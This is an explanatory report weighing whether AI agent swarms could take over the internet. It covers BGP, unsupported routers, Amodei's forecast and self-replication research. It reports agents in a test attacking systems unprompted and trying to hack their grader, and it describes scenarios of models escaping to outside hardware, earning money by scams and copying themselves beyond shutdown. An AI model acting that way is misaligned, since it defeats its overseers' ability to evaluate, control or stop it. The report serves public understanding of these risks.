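# Could AI agents take over the internet through its old weaknesses?

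## How the internet's older parts work and what it would mean to seize them

The internet is a collection of separately run networks that agree to carry one another's traffic, and nobody owns the whole. Internet providers, universities, banks, cloud companies and armies each run their own networks. Engineers call a network under one operator an autonomous system if it exchanges routes with other networks. Huston (2026), in *BGP in 2025*, counted about 77,900 of them in January 2026. Much of what holds the internet together is old. The method networks use to find each other dates from 1989, and many of the devices that connect homes and offices are no longer supported by their makers. Both are legacy systems, meaning equipment, software or protocols still in use after their design has become outdated or their vendor has stopped supporting them.

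In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over "the entire internet" within six to 12 months. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported immediate objections from experienced security specialists. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps toward a goal, and a swarm is many such agents working on one task at the same time. Judging the warning requires some knowledge of what there is to take over.

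### Networks, routers and addresses

A router is a machine that receives data and passes it on toward its destination. The box that connects a home to its internet provider is a small router. Providers run much larger ones, and where two networks meet, each has a border router that connects directly to the other's.

Data travels to numerical addresses. Networks announce these in address blocks, which are runs of consecutive addresses, and five regional registries record who holds each block. Huston found about 1.05 million announced blocks at the start of 2026, containing some 3.1 billion addresses. Those figures cover the older of the internet's two address formats, which about 57% of users still relied on entirely at the end of 2025.

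The networks differ greatly in role and size. Only about 11,400 of them carry traffic for others, while the remaining 66,500 carry just their own. A single US Department of Defense network announces about 225 million addresses, and Amazon's main network announces about 155 million, roughly a twentieth of the total. The smallest block that other networks will generally accept holds 256 addresses. The meaning of "most of the internet" therefore depends on whether one counts networks, addresses or traffic.

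### How networks trade routes

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP, to tell each other which addresses they can reach. Suppose a university holds a block of addresses. Its border router announces to a neighbouring provider that it can deliver data to that block. The provider's router adopts this route if it is better than any other it has stored for the block. It then adds its network's number to the list of networks along the path and announces the route to its own neighbours. Their routers do the same, and the route spreads until routers on the other side of the world have a path to the university, although their operators have never dealt with it. If the university's link fails, a withdrawal spreads the same way, and each router falls back on the next best route it has stored.

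Each operator decides what counts as a "better" route. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director's *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024) describes the usual policy, which is to prefer routes learned from customers, or paths that cross fewer networks. But routers are built to choose a route to a smaller, more specific block over a route to a larger block that contains it. Operators use this rule every day to steer traffic, but it also allows a mistaken announcement of a small block to override a correct announcement of a larger one.

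The internet has no central routing table that an intruder could alter or defenders could consult. Huston compared the routing tables visible from 1,026 vantage points and found that their totals differed by around 50,000 routes, because each network's table depends on its position in the internet.

### Why the protocol rests on trust

Kirk Lougheed of Cisco and Yakov Rekhter of IBM wrote BGP over lunch in a conference cafeteria in 1989, according to Jabloner's *The Two-Napkin Protocol* (2015). APNIC Labs, the research arm of the Asia-Pacific address registry, estimates that the internet they were designing for had about 500 networks and 10,000 address blocks. Routing information was public anyway, so the designers saw little to gain from protecting the connections that carried it, and they included no check on the content. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, describes BGP as one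 of the protocols "designed before the Internet environment became perilous" in its *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis* (2006).

According to the White House office, BGP has no built-in way to check whether a network has the authority to announce a given block of addresses, whether a message between neighbours is genuine and unaltered, whether information from distant networks is authentic, or whether an announcement breaks the commercial terms between two networks. Unless an operator has added filters, a router handles a false announcement the same way as a true one.

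A BGP hijack is a false route announcement that draws traffic meant for someone else's addresses. Engineers usually call it a route leak if the cause is a configuration mistake. Madory (2023), in *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents*, cautions that experts disagree about how to distinguish the two, since some incidents mix accident with intent and the intent behind others is unknown. A system of signed records called RPKI now lets networks reject routes announced by the wrong network, though not every network uses it.

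APNIC Labs gives two reasons why nobody has replaced BGP despite its obvious gaps. The internet's size makes change slow, and BGP is unusually easy to patch because operators can add a feature gradually, without the whole internet having to switch at once. This has kept the design usable at more than 150 times the number of networks its designers had in mind. The White House office adds that the losses from a bad route often fall on someone other than the operator who would have to pay to prevent it. That probably explains more of the slow progress on security than APNIC's reasons do, because gradual improvement was technically possible all along, but operators had little to gain by going first.

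### Old devices and how intruders collect them

One person can replace an old home router, whereas replacing BGP would take agreement among tens of thousands of operators. But that person has to notice that the router needs replacing, which is hard because it keeps forwarding data as well as before. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025) explains that a device reaches "end of life" when its manufacturer no longer sells or supports it and so no longer issues security updates. Routers from 2010 or earlier are probably in this state. Any flaw found after support ends stays open for as long as the router is plugged in.

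Bursztein, in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, describes internet-connected household devices as "set and forget" products, whose owners are unlikely to install updates by hand. Businesses have much the same problem with edge devices, which are the routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways that sit at the boundary of an organisation's network and can be reached from the public internet. In *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the US cybersecurity agency CISA urges organisations to scan their own networks for undocumented and outdated equipment, which suggests that some do not know what they have. The agencies also warn that the risks of an unsupported device become harder and more expensive to manage as it ages. In February 2026 CISA ordered US federal agencies to replace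 such equipment, as Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reported. The order does not apply to private organisations or households.

Intruders can get into some devices without exploiting a software flaw, by using the default credentials, which are the user name and password set at the factory. Manufacturers have often put the same pair on every unit of a model, so if an owner never changes them, strangers already know how to log in.

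A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without a person's help. A botnet is a set of compromised machines that take orders from one remote controller through a command server. A worm can build a botnet. Mirai, which Bursztein calls both a worm and a botnet, captured cameras and home routers in 2016. It copied itself from device to device, and the captured devices then took orders from central servers. Many botnets grow without a worm, for instance when criminals break into devices from their own servers or trick people into installing a program.

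### Four things an intruder can gain

Intruders gain very different things in each of these events, though news coverage tends to use "hacked" for all of them.

One possible gain is traffic meant for someone else. A hijacker can discard it, which causes an outage, or can inspect it or impersonate the intended recipient. The White House office connects route hijacks with theft, extortion and state espionage. Hijacking a route does not give the hijacker control of the machines at either end. Encryption limits what the hijacker can read, although Madory describes cryptocurrency thefts in which attackers got around it.

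A captured camera or home router is worth little as a machine, but it has an internet connection and an address that looks like an ordinary household's. Many such devices together can flood a website with more requests than it can handle. Criminals also rent them out as residential proxies, which let customers hide the origin of their traffic by sending it through a stranger's home. The FBI's *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026) describes one such business, whose supplier had infected routers and other devices in about 163 countries.

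Computing power is the ability to run demanding programs on someone else's hardware, and controlling many devices doesn't guarantee it. A doorbell camera's processor can do little beyond running the camera, so a hundred thousand such cameras are a poor substitute for a few racks of data-centre machines. This hardly matters for ordinary botnets, because relaying traffic takes little computation. It matters more for an AI agent, which needs hardware that can run its model.

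Another kind of control is access to an organisation's files, accounts and internal machines. A single device, such as an old firewall, can be enough to gain that access, even if the device itself holds nothing worth stealing. The CISA fact sheet warns that attackers working for states use unsupported edge devices as entry points into the modern, well-maintained networks behind them.

One of these gains can lead to another, but none guarantees the rest. Someone with half a million captured cameras may be unable to read one company's email, and a spy inside that company may have almost no bandwidth. Anyone who claims that AI agents could "take over the internet" therefore needs to specify which of these gains the agents would hold, and how much of each.

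### How to compare one seizure with another

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, made a similar point when Sabin asked her about Amodei's warning. "The more useful question is what 'take over' means operationally," she said. Any answer has to cover how hard the seizure was, how much of it an AI agent did without people, and how far it reached. The three scales below were devised for this report, not taken from a standard, and are meant only for comparing very different incidents.

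| Scale | Grade | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Low | Reusing published tools or default settings | A thief walks down a street trying door handles |
| Skill | Medium | Adapting known techniques to a target | A locksmith adjusts a textbook method to open an unusual lock |
| Skill | High | Finding new flaws or building new tools | An engineer discovers an unknown weakness in a popular lock and makes a tool to open it |
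| Autonomy | Assisted | A person directs each step | A learner drives while the instructor calls out every turn |
| Autonomy | Delegated | A person sets the goal and the agent does the rest | A passenger names an address and the taxi driver finds the way |
| Autonomy | Independent | The agent also chooses its targets and obtains its own computing power | A driver decides where to go and earns the fuel money along the way |
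| Extent | Diversion | Control of some traffic for hours | A false detour sign sends cars down the wrong road for an afternoon |
| Extent | Partial seizure | Control of many machines for weeks or more | A gang with copied keys uses hundreds of a city's delivery vans for a month |
| Extent | Takeover | Control of most networks that withstands removal | The gang runs most of the city's roads and the police cannot dislodge it |

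The skill scale grades the work an attack needed, not the attacker's talent. A brilliant programmer who logs in with a factory password has done low-skill work. An attack's grade can also fall over time. Finding a flaw may take high skill, but once somebody publishes a working tool for it, the next attacker only needs to run the tool. Old equipment is such an easy target partly because somebody else has often done the hard part years earlier.

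The autonomy scale applies only where an AI agent took part. The step from delegated to independent operation is larger than it may look, because an independent agent would have to find or pay for its own hardware and then keep it. A delegated agent works through a customer's account with an AI company and can no longer act once the company closes that account.

Extent is the least tidy of the three because it combines how much someone controls with how long the control lasts. A diversion can last for days and a large botnet can collapse within a week of its discovery, so in such cases it is better to give both the size and the duration than to argue about the label. Takeover is a deliberately demanding grade. By Huston's count, "most networks" would mean about 39,000 autonomous systems, each with its own staff, equipment and practices. That number is a crude threshold because the 11,400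 networks that carry other people's traffic matter far more than a typical network at the edge. Control of a large share of those would count as takeover even if the total fell short. The requirement that control withstand removal is harder to dispute, since an outage that engineers repair by the evening is a serious incident but not a takeover.

Besides skill, autonomy and extent, some attacks require a privileged position, meaning an account, contract or trusted role that technical skill alone does not give. A pharmacist, for example, will fill a prescription only from a licensed prescriber, even though anyone can learn what one looks like. Similarly, a border router accepts BGP announcements from the neighbours its operator has agreed to connect with, which do not include household customers. To spread a false route, an attacker must already run a network with such a connection, or buy,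 steal or talk their way into using one.

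## The case that AI agents could soon take over the internet

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that in six to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards. The warning takes up a single sentence of an essay on the broader subject of how fast companies are improving AI models. The essay appeared on 12 September 2026, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, so the period he had in mind runs from March to September 2027.

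The forecast is more limited than it sounds. Amodei described what a swarm might be able to do, but gave no probability that one would do it. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, also reported that the danger would arise only if companies didn't spend more time on safeguards.

### Why Amodei thinks it could happen

Amodei relied on two developments. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI models now help to build their successors. He also cited an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' behaviour worried him more than the damage they did. They attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, some put their own test results at risk to help the group, and they tried to hack into the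 program that graded them.

He argues that these agents already had a dangerous tendency and were limited only by their capabilities. If developers make the next swarm much more capable but no better behaved, the same conduct could be catastrophic. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own, so he does not see this one as a failure unique to OpenAI.

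The argument is fairly strong on behaviour, because the incident shows that a large group of agents can start attacking outsiders without being told to. The incident is much weaker evidence about scale, because the agents broke into one company while running on computing power that OpenAI supplied and could in principle withdraw. In his forecast, Amodei does not explain how a swarm would get from there to controlling machines all over the internet, what would keep it running once its developer noticed, or how he arrived at the damage figure.

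Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied within hours that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators, as Amodei had. The reply that Franzen quotes supports the slowdown but does not mention a botnet.

### Copies that nobody could switch off

Others have tried to explain how a swarm could survive its developer's attempts to stop it. They start from the fact that an AI model is a set of files. The most important files contain the weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run a copy of the model, and shutting down one copy doesn't affect the others.

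Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned a few days before Amodei's essay appeared and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Hall, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). He expected AI systems to become superhuman soon and to seize real power and resources, according to a Chinese profile, *“拔掉插头也没用”，AI吓跑工程师* (笛苇, 2026), whose headline begins "Pulling the plug is no use". That prediction alone does not explain how AI systems would seize power.

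Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, warned that a rogue AI could "copy itself to thousands of computers", after which nobody would be able to shut it down (Landymore, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). Palisade had just found that models could copy themselves onto other machines without human help.

*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, on how a company's private model might escape the company's control. He said an agent bending the rules to reach its goal could arrange to run on an outside cloud provider's hardware. Its developer could no longer stop it, and whoever was paying for the hardware might not know it was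 there. "They can't unplug you," Aguirre said. He suggested the agent could then spread by hacking more hardware or by getting money, such as Bitcoin.

In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to spread by themselves across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They warned that people would struggle to shut down such a replicator "since there's no centralized point to shut off". The police can disrupt an ordinary botnet by seizing its command servers, but a botnet may not need those servers if the captured devices can run the AI model themselves.

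Their experiments support part of this. A model with nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, and stronger models completed the whole sequence. But Anthropic had simplified these tests and removed some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman project that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, and that small models that spread on their own may be possible soon after.

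The research addressed a common objection to Amodei's forecast, that AI models are too large to move easily and need more computing power than they could find outside a data centre. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports the company's answer that a model could assemble the computing power it needs from many cheap devices, and might later get into data centres for more.

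Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days. Even at three days per doubling, one captured device would become about a million after 20 doublings, or two months. This is an upper limit for that rate, not a forecast, because it assumes that suitable devices never run short and that nobody interferes. Anthropic advised making systems harder to infect but also preparing "to deal with a world where they are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

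Amodei's essay describes a rather different danger. He imagined a swarm more capable than the best agents of summer 2026, while Zhou and Freeman describe small models spreading slowly across insecure devices. Their work supports the "persistent" part of his forecast more strongly than the "entire internet" part.

### Earlier versions of the worry

Security researchers worried about a rapid takeover long before AI could play a part in one. In 2002 Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver concluded, in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, that a well-designed worm could capture most of the machines vulnerable to it within minutes, before people could respond. But a conventional worm can enter only machines with weaknesses its makers designed it to exploit. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Reuters that the possibility of an AI worm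 that could improvise troubled him. Such a worm would spread far more slowly than the one described in 2002, but it might get into kinds of devices its makers had never considered.

AI researchers came to the subject by asking what a model could do if it escaped human control. In 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, whose team later became the AI evaluation group METR, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. They warned that once a system had this ability, it might be much harder to limit what else it could do. They built four simple agents, which completed only the easiest of the test tasks.

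METR developed the idea in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In this scenario, agents escape human control, earn money (for instance from scams), and spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. The agents would mainly buy hardware rather than capture it, so the scenario is stronger support for self-sustaining AI agents than for a botnet. METR has since investigated the Hugging Face intrusion and, according to Franzen, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. This is evidence that agents can cooperate, but these agents did not have to find their own hardware.

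The abilities that these researchers worried about have improved quickly. In 2025 AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that none of seven leading models could perform every component of replication. The best models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies on it and keep their access. By October 2026 Anthropic had reported complete replication, though only in simplified tests. The two sets of tests are not directly comparable, but together they give reason to take replication seriously.

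### The argument in six premises

These claims fit together into a single argument:

1. The internet contains a great many weakly protected machines.
2. People of modest skill have already captured large numbers of them.
3. AI agents now match or exceed those people's skill.
4. One agent can become thousands of copies that work in parallel.
5. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run on their own hardware, leave no company able to switch the agents off.
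6. Captured machines can pay for further captures, in computing power or in money.

If all six are true, a swarm could start small and grow without human help into a botnet that nobody could easily remove.

Amodei assumes without argument that there are many weak machines, but others give reasons to believe it. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, refers to "a sea of vulnerable targets". Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software. This is probably the safest of the six premises, given how many routers are still in use after their makers stopped supporting them.

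The claim about people of modest skill is implicit in Amodei's word "botnet", which suggests that agents would repeat on a larger scale what criminals have done for years. He does not argue for the claim, but it affects how capable agents would have to be. An agent need not be brilliant to capture a hundred thousand cameras if beginners can do it with published tools, but it would need more skill if the largest botnets depended on rare talent. Only the history of actual botnets can settle this, and Amodei's forecast does not draw on it.

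Supporters argue that agents are skilled enough. Amodei extrapolates from recent progress, and Goldstein points to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that learned to break into software that experts had considered among the most secure in the world. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), drawing on cases between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that attackers with AI can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, and that the advantages extend well beyond finding new flaws. These advantages may matter more for botnets than the ability to break into highly secure software. However, the attackers in these cases were people using Claude, so the report leaves open how well an agent would do if it had to choose its own targets and find its own computing power.

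Part of the evidence that agents can work in parallel comes from the Hugging Face incident, in which they divided up tasks and shared what they discovered. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer of the security company HackerOne, told Hall that with 10,000 agents coordinating, "it's the power of the collective". She thought that a sufficiently motivated and clever group would eventually "figure out a way". Hall adds that existing defences were developed against human attackers, who have to sleep. These are good reasons to expect a swarm to find more weaknesses than one agent would, but they do not show that it could coordinate as well on captured household devices as the Hugging Face agents did on a leading AI company's hardware.

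Anthropic and others have also argued for the premise about open-weight models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the models the company expects to spread are cheap and freely available. According to Scientific American, researchers in Toronto have already built a prototype worm around a freely downloadable model, in an isolated virtual environment. A company cannot recall a model's files once it has released them, so the premise is sound, though limited.

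But it is hard to reconcile with the claim about skill. The most impressive hacking that supporters cite was done by Claude Mythos and an internal OpenAI model, and neither developer has released its model's weights. The models that might fit on a TV box are much weaker. The argument works only if a single model is both skilled enough to break into machines and able to run without its developer's permission. Small models might catch up, as Zhou and Freeman project, or a powerful private model might escape, as Aguirre imagines. Supporters can also reply that old, neglected devices take little skill to capture, so a fairly weak model would be enough. That reply is the most convincing of the three, though it applies only to the internet's weakest machines.

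The idea that captured machines can help capture more is the closest of the six to an assumption. Aguirre offers it as a possibility. Zhou and Freeman's doubling time depends on it, because the number of captured devices can double only if each one, on average, helps capture another before its owner unplugs or repairs it. Anthropic has demonstrated replication on a simplified test network, where no owners or internet providers were trying to stop it. The step from household gadgets to data-centre processors, which would speed up growth most, is still only a suggestion.

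Even if all six premises hold, the agents would have only a very large and durable botnet, which is a partial seizure of the internet rather than a takeover. None of the premises concerns the border routers and trusted connections between networks. Proponents could probably best close this gap by pointing out how much of the internet depends on a few companies. Ortutay recalls that in 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. A swarm that got inside such a firm could do harm far beyond the machines it had captured, perhaps enough to reach Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars without controlling most networks. But a swarm could not gain privileged access to a firm's update system merely by capturing more household devices.

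## The case that takeover is implausible, and a middle view

Security specialists have raised four main objections to Amodei's forecast. They argue that the internet is too varied for one attacker to take over, that the best AI models need hardware few places have, that nobody has explained how the botnet would survive, and that defenders already know how to stop the kinds of attack agents use. These objections don't depend on one another. Some specialists take a middle view, that takeover is the wrong thing to worry about because agents could do enormous damage without it.

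### Too many kinds of network

Numa Dhamani told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be expensive and nearly impossible, even for AI agents. She finds it hard to picture a single takeover because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Knowing how to break into one maker's home routers usually helps little with another maker's, and even less with a bank's servers.

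The improvising worm that worried Zhengxiong Li might get further than a conventional one, but the variety of systems on the internet would still slow it down, because it would have to work out how to attack each kind separately. A takeover within a year therefore looks very unlikely, but the time and money needed to attack so many kinds of system could fall as models improve.

Variety also gives less protection where networks share a protocol or a supplier. All autonomous systems use BGP, whatever other equipment they run, and thousands of companies may use the same supplier's software. But an attacker needs a privileged position to exploit either on a large scale. Dhamani's objection is therefore most convincing against a swarm that has to break into one type of machine after another.

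### Hardware and running costs

Jacob Coxon told CBS News that people could not "unplug" a leading AI model once its developer had deployed it, because the model would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, a former security specialist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, disagrees. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports his argument that these models need "ultraspecialist" machines that "are functionally supercomputers" and exist almost entirely in data centres. He therefore saw "a zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could extract themselves and run in the wild.

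John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made much the same argument to Ortutay. He could imagine things getting out of hand if a model reappeared in Russia whenever someone shut it down elsewhere, but he called this "completely unrealistic" because so few facilities can run today's smartest models. He said he would find the fears more realistic if there were even theoretical evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. About three weeks later, Anthropic published experimental evidence of this, though only from a simplified network. The evidence addresses his doubt about copying better than his doubt about hardware, since a copied model still needs a machine that can run it.

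Tait's argument makes it very hard to believe that a top model could run on hijacked cameras and TV boxes. But it doesn't apply to small models, and it doesn't rule out the escape Anthony Aguirre described, in which a copy runs in somebody else's data centre. "Zero" is therefore too strong. Still, a data centre's owner pays for the electricity and can cut it off, so a model confined to data centres would be far easier to remove than one spread across millions of homes.

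Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, focuses more on running costs. He told Sabin that a traditional botnet costs its controller little to maintain once it has captured its devices, but an AI swarm needs a model and computing power for as long as it operates. Attackers who use a commercial model depend on a company that can watch them and close their accounts. Attackers who use an open-weight model avoid that company but have to pay for the computing themselves. Lee said that either arrangement places a clear constraint on attackers that has never existed for botnets.

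Attackers have already begun to get around the first of these restraints. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described several cases in which malicious users switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. The cost of computing would restrain attackers only if they had to buy it, and Zhou and Freeman experimented with household devices to try to show that a model might be able to run on hijacked hardware instead. Even then, the computation needed to run a model would limit how fast a swarm could grow.

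### No account of how the botnet would last

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said Amodei's forecast "is not a credible warning". According to Johnson, Martin complained that Amodei had not explained how the agents would exploit so many machines, how the botnet would persist, or how it would escape law enforcement. He also criticised the heads of AI companies for issuing dire warnings with little transparency and for presenting rogue AI as inevitable.

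Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched." He told Sabin that people can invent endless "science-fiction plots" if they never have to show how an idea would become reality.

Anthropic's October research on self-replicating models was a partial answer. Geo News reported that Martin called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap TVs was not a security crisis.

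That understates the research findings, because the stronger models did replicate in full. But Martin's original complaint is still largely valid, since the experiments did not test whether a botnet would survive people trying to remove it. His suspicion about motive is harder to assess. Anthropic may gain if customers and governments think its models are powerful, but Amodei used the warning to argue for slowing down the industry his company makes its money in.

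### Defences that already exist

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade leads threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He takes the summer's incidents seriously but thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from them. He told Johnson that it is "magical thinking" to assume that AI will be able to hack everything, and therefore control everything, and therefore kill everyone. He would rather see businesses and open-source maintainers strengthen their systems.

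According to Ortutay, he blames the Hugging Face break-in on negligence and denies that a super-capable AI went rogue. Vishal Misra of Columbia University agrees, saying that OpenAI ran the agents in "extremely lax" sandboxes (isolated environments meant to contain them) and that the agents communicated because their training rewarded them for it. OpenAI had also turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous behaviour, because it was testing how well the agents could hack.

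Matt Hartman, a former senior cybersecurity official at CISA, says AI companies can monitor what agents do, restrict their permissions and watch for unusual behaviour. He accepts that these precautions would reduce capability and speed somewhat, a familiar trade-off for security teams.

If these three are right, the incident is weaker evidence of a dangerous tendency in AI agents than Amodei supposes. But negligence is not a very reassuring explanation. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), by the journalist Alexander Martin. Ordinary precautions might have stopped many of these intrusions, but the companies best placed to take precautions had evidently not taken enough. Hartman's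 controls also work only on models that a company runs itself, because nobody can impose permissions on a stranger's downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

### Hutchins on "machine speed"

Defences against models that no company controls have to be on the networks under attack. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues that well-known defences are enough. His MalwareTech article, *Machine Speed is a lie*, was online by early September 2026, before Amodei's essay. It responds to security companies that claim AI attackers now move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them.

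Hutchins points out that automated attacks are old. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the then-tiny internet in less than 24 hours. In 2003 the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached almost every vulnerable machine. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins also doubts that most criminals want them, because an underground market already sells malware, spam and stolen network access as ready-made services that work better and cost less.

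Some attacks still need a person at the keyboard. In a typical ransomware attack, an intruder who has got into one machine works by hand to take control of the company's whole network. AI might speed this up, so Hutchins looks at "breakout time", the time intruders take to get from the first machine to another one or to a more powerful account. The security company CrowdStrike put the average at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. But the average was already falling before ChatGPT launched, and he sees little evidence that AI is the reason.

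He also cites a test in which AISI had Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses and no defenders. The model gained full control in three of ten attempts. Hutchins estimates that each attempt cost $2,500 to $12,500, or roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, enough for a criminal to hire several people. But AISI found that performance was still improving as the model approached its spending limit, so a bigger budget might have led to more successes.

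He advises companies to "do the basics, and do them well". They should take steps that don't require AI, such as keeping stored passwords out of an intruder's reach, giving every machine a different administrator password, stopping machines from contacting one another without good reason, and automatically isolating any machine that shows clear signs of a break-in.

A reply on a security blog, flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, accepts all of this advice but criticises how Hutchins uses evidence:

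- Hutchins treats CrowdStrike's breakout times as solid but dismisses another figure from the same report, an 89% increase in attacks by people using AI.
- His claim that few attackers have adopted AI depends on his private knowledge of criminal operations, which outsiders can no more check than they can check CrowdStrike's data.
- He calculates the price of attacks with Mythos Preview, a model that only about forty approved organisations could use and that criminals could not buy.
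- He dates attackers' access to generative AI from November 2022, although programmers could already use GitHub Copilot and GPT-3 in 2021.

The complaint about dates matters mostly because CrowdStrike's graph begins in 2021, which leaves almost no period before AI for comparison. The AI tools of 2021 probably did little to speed up break-ins, but the record is too short to be strong evidence for either side.

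On price, the blogger reports that the security company AISLE reproduced one of Mythos's best-known findings with eight open-weight models, one of which cost 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). This does not refute Hutchins's estimate, because finding a flaw in software is a much smaller job than taking control of a company's network. A better counterexample is an amateur in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with commercial AI tools, according to session logs the research group OALABS published in June. Hutchins had written that AI-automated attacks were still "extremely rare", and he did not mention this case.

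The criticism weakens Hutchins's claim that attackers have not adopted AI more than his claim that basic defences work. But those defences need someone to maintain them. The company networks he is writing about usually have such a person, while forgotten home routers do not. His historical examples also support Amodei's side in one respect, because they show that quite simple programs could capture nearly all the machines vulnerable to them.

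Other specialists disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. Maschmeyer (2026) argued in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* that defenders probably will, because AI excels at detection but struggles with deception. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in September that attackers can for now use AI more freely than defenders, and expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result. Hutchins also suspects that AI is currently better at attack, which is one reason he wants companies to rely on defences that don't need it. If Maschmeyer is right about deception, a swarm might break into machines more easily than it could stay hidden on them, and a persistent botnet would need to do both.

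### Impossible, or only unproven?

Few of these people rule out a takeover. Tait comes closest, but his "zero chance" applies to Anthropic's most capable models and to today's hardware. Thickstun's objection has the same limits, and overall he judges a takeover unlikely "anytime soon". Dhamani's "nearly impossible" is broader, because the internet will remain varied however good the models become.

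The others claim less. Martin and Notch say Amodei has not shown how a takeover would work. Lee identifies a weakness that a swarm would have but an ordinary botnet would not. Hutchins says he has seen no sign of major AI attacks and promises to be "the first to raise the alarm" if they begin. Guerrero-Saade thinks the arguments for catastrophe are badly reasoned. Hartman thinks companies can manage the risk if they take the right precautions, which leaves open what might happen if they don't.

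Martin and Notch have shown that Amodei's forecast lacks support where it most needs it, but not that takeover is improbable, since a claim that nobody has demonstrated may still be true. Amodei predicted that something unprecedented will become possible within a year. That prediction needs better evidence than one that it will become possible eventually.

Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks recent incidents make it reasonable to consider that AI models could spread autonomously, but warns against treating this as a prediction. According to Geo News, she told Reuters that the likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". That is probably true, but it is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk.

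### Damage without a takeover

Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, thinks persistent swarms could cause "many billions in damage today". He told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, said a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". He thinks thousands of agents making fairly good decisions very quickly could cause significant disruption.

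On this view, the damage Amodei predicted could happen without the takeover. An attacker who disabled a large payment company for a week would control hardly any of the internet but would harm shops and customers in many countries.

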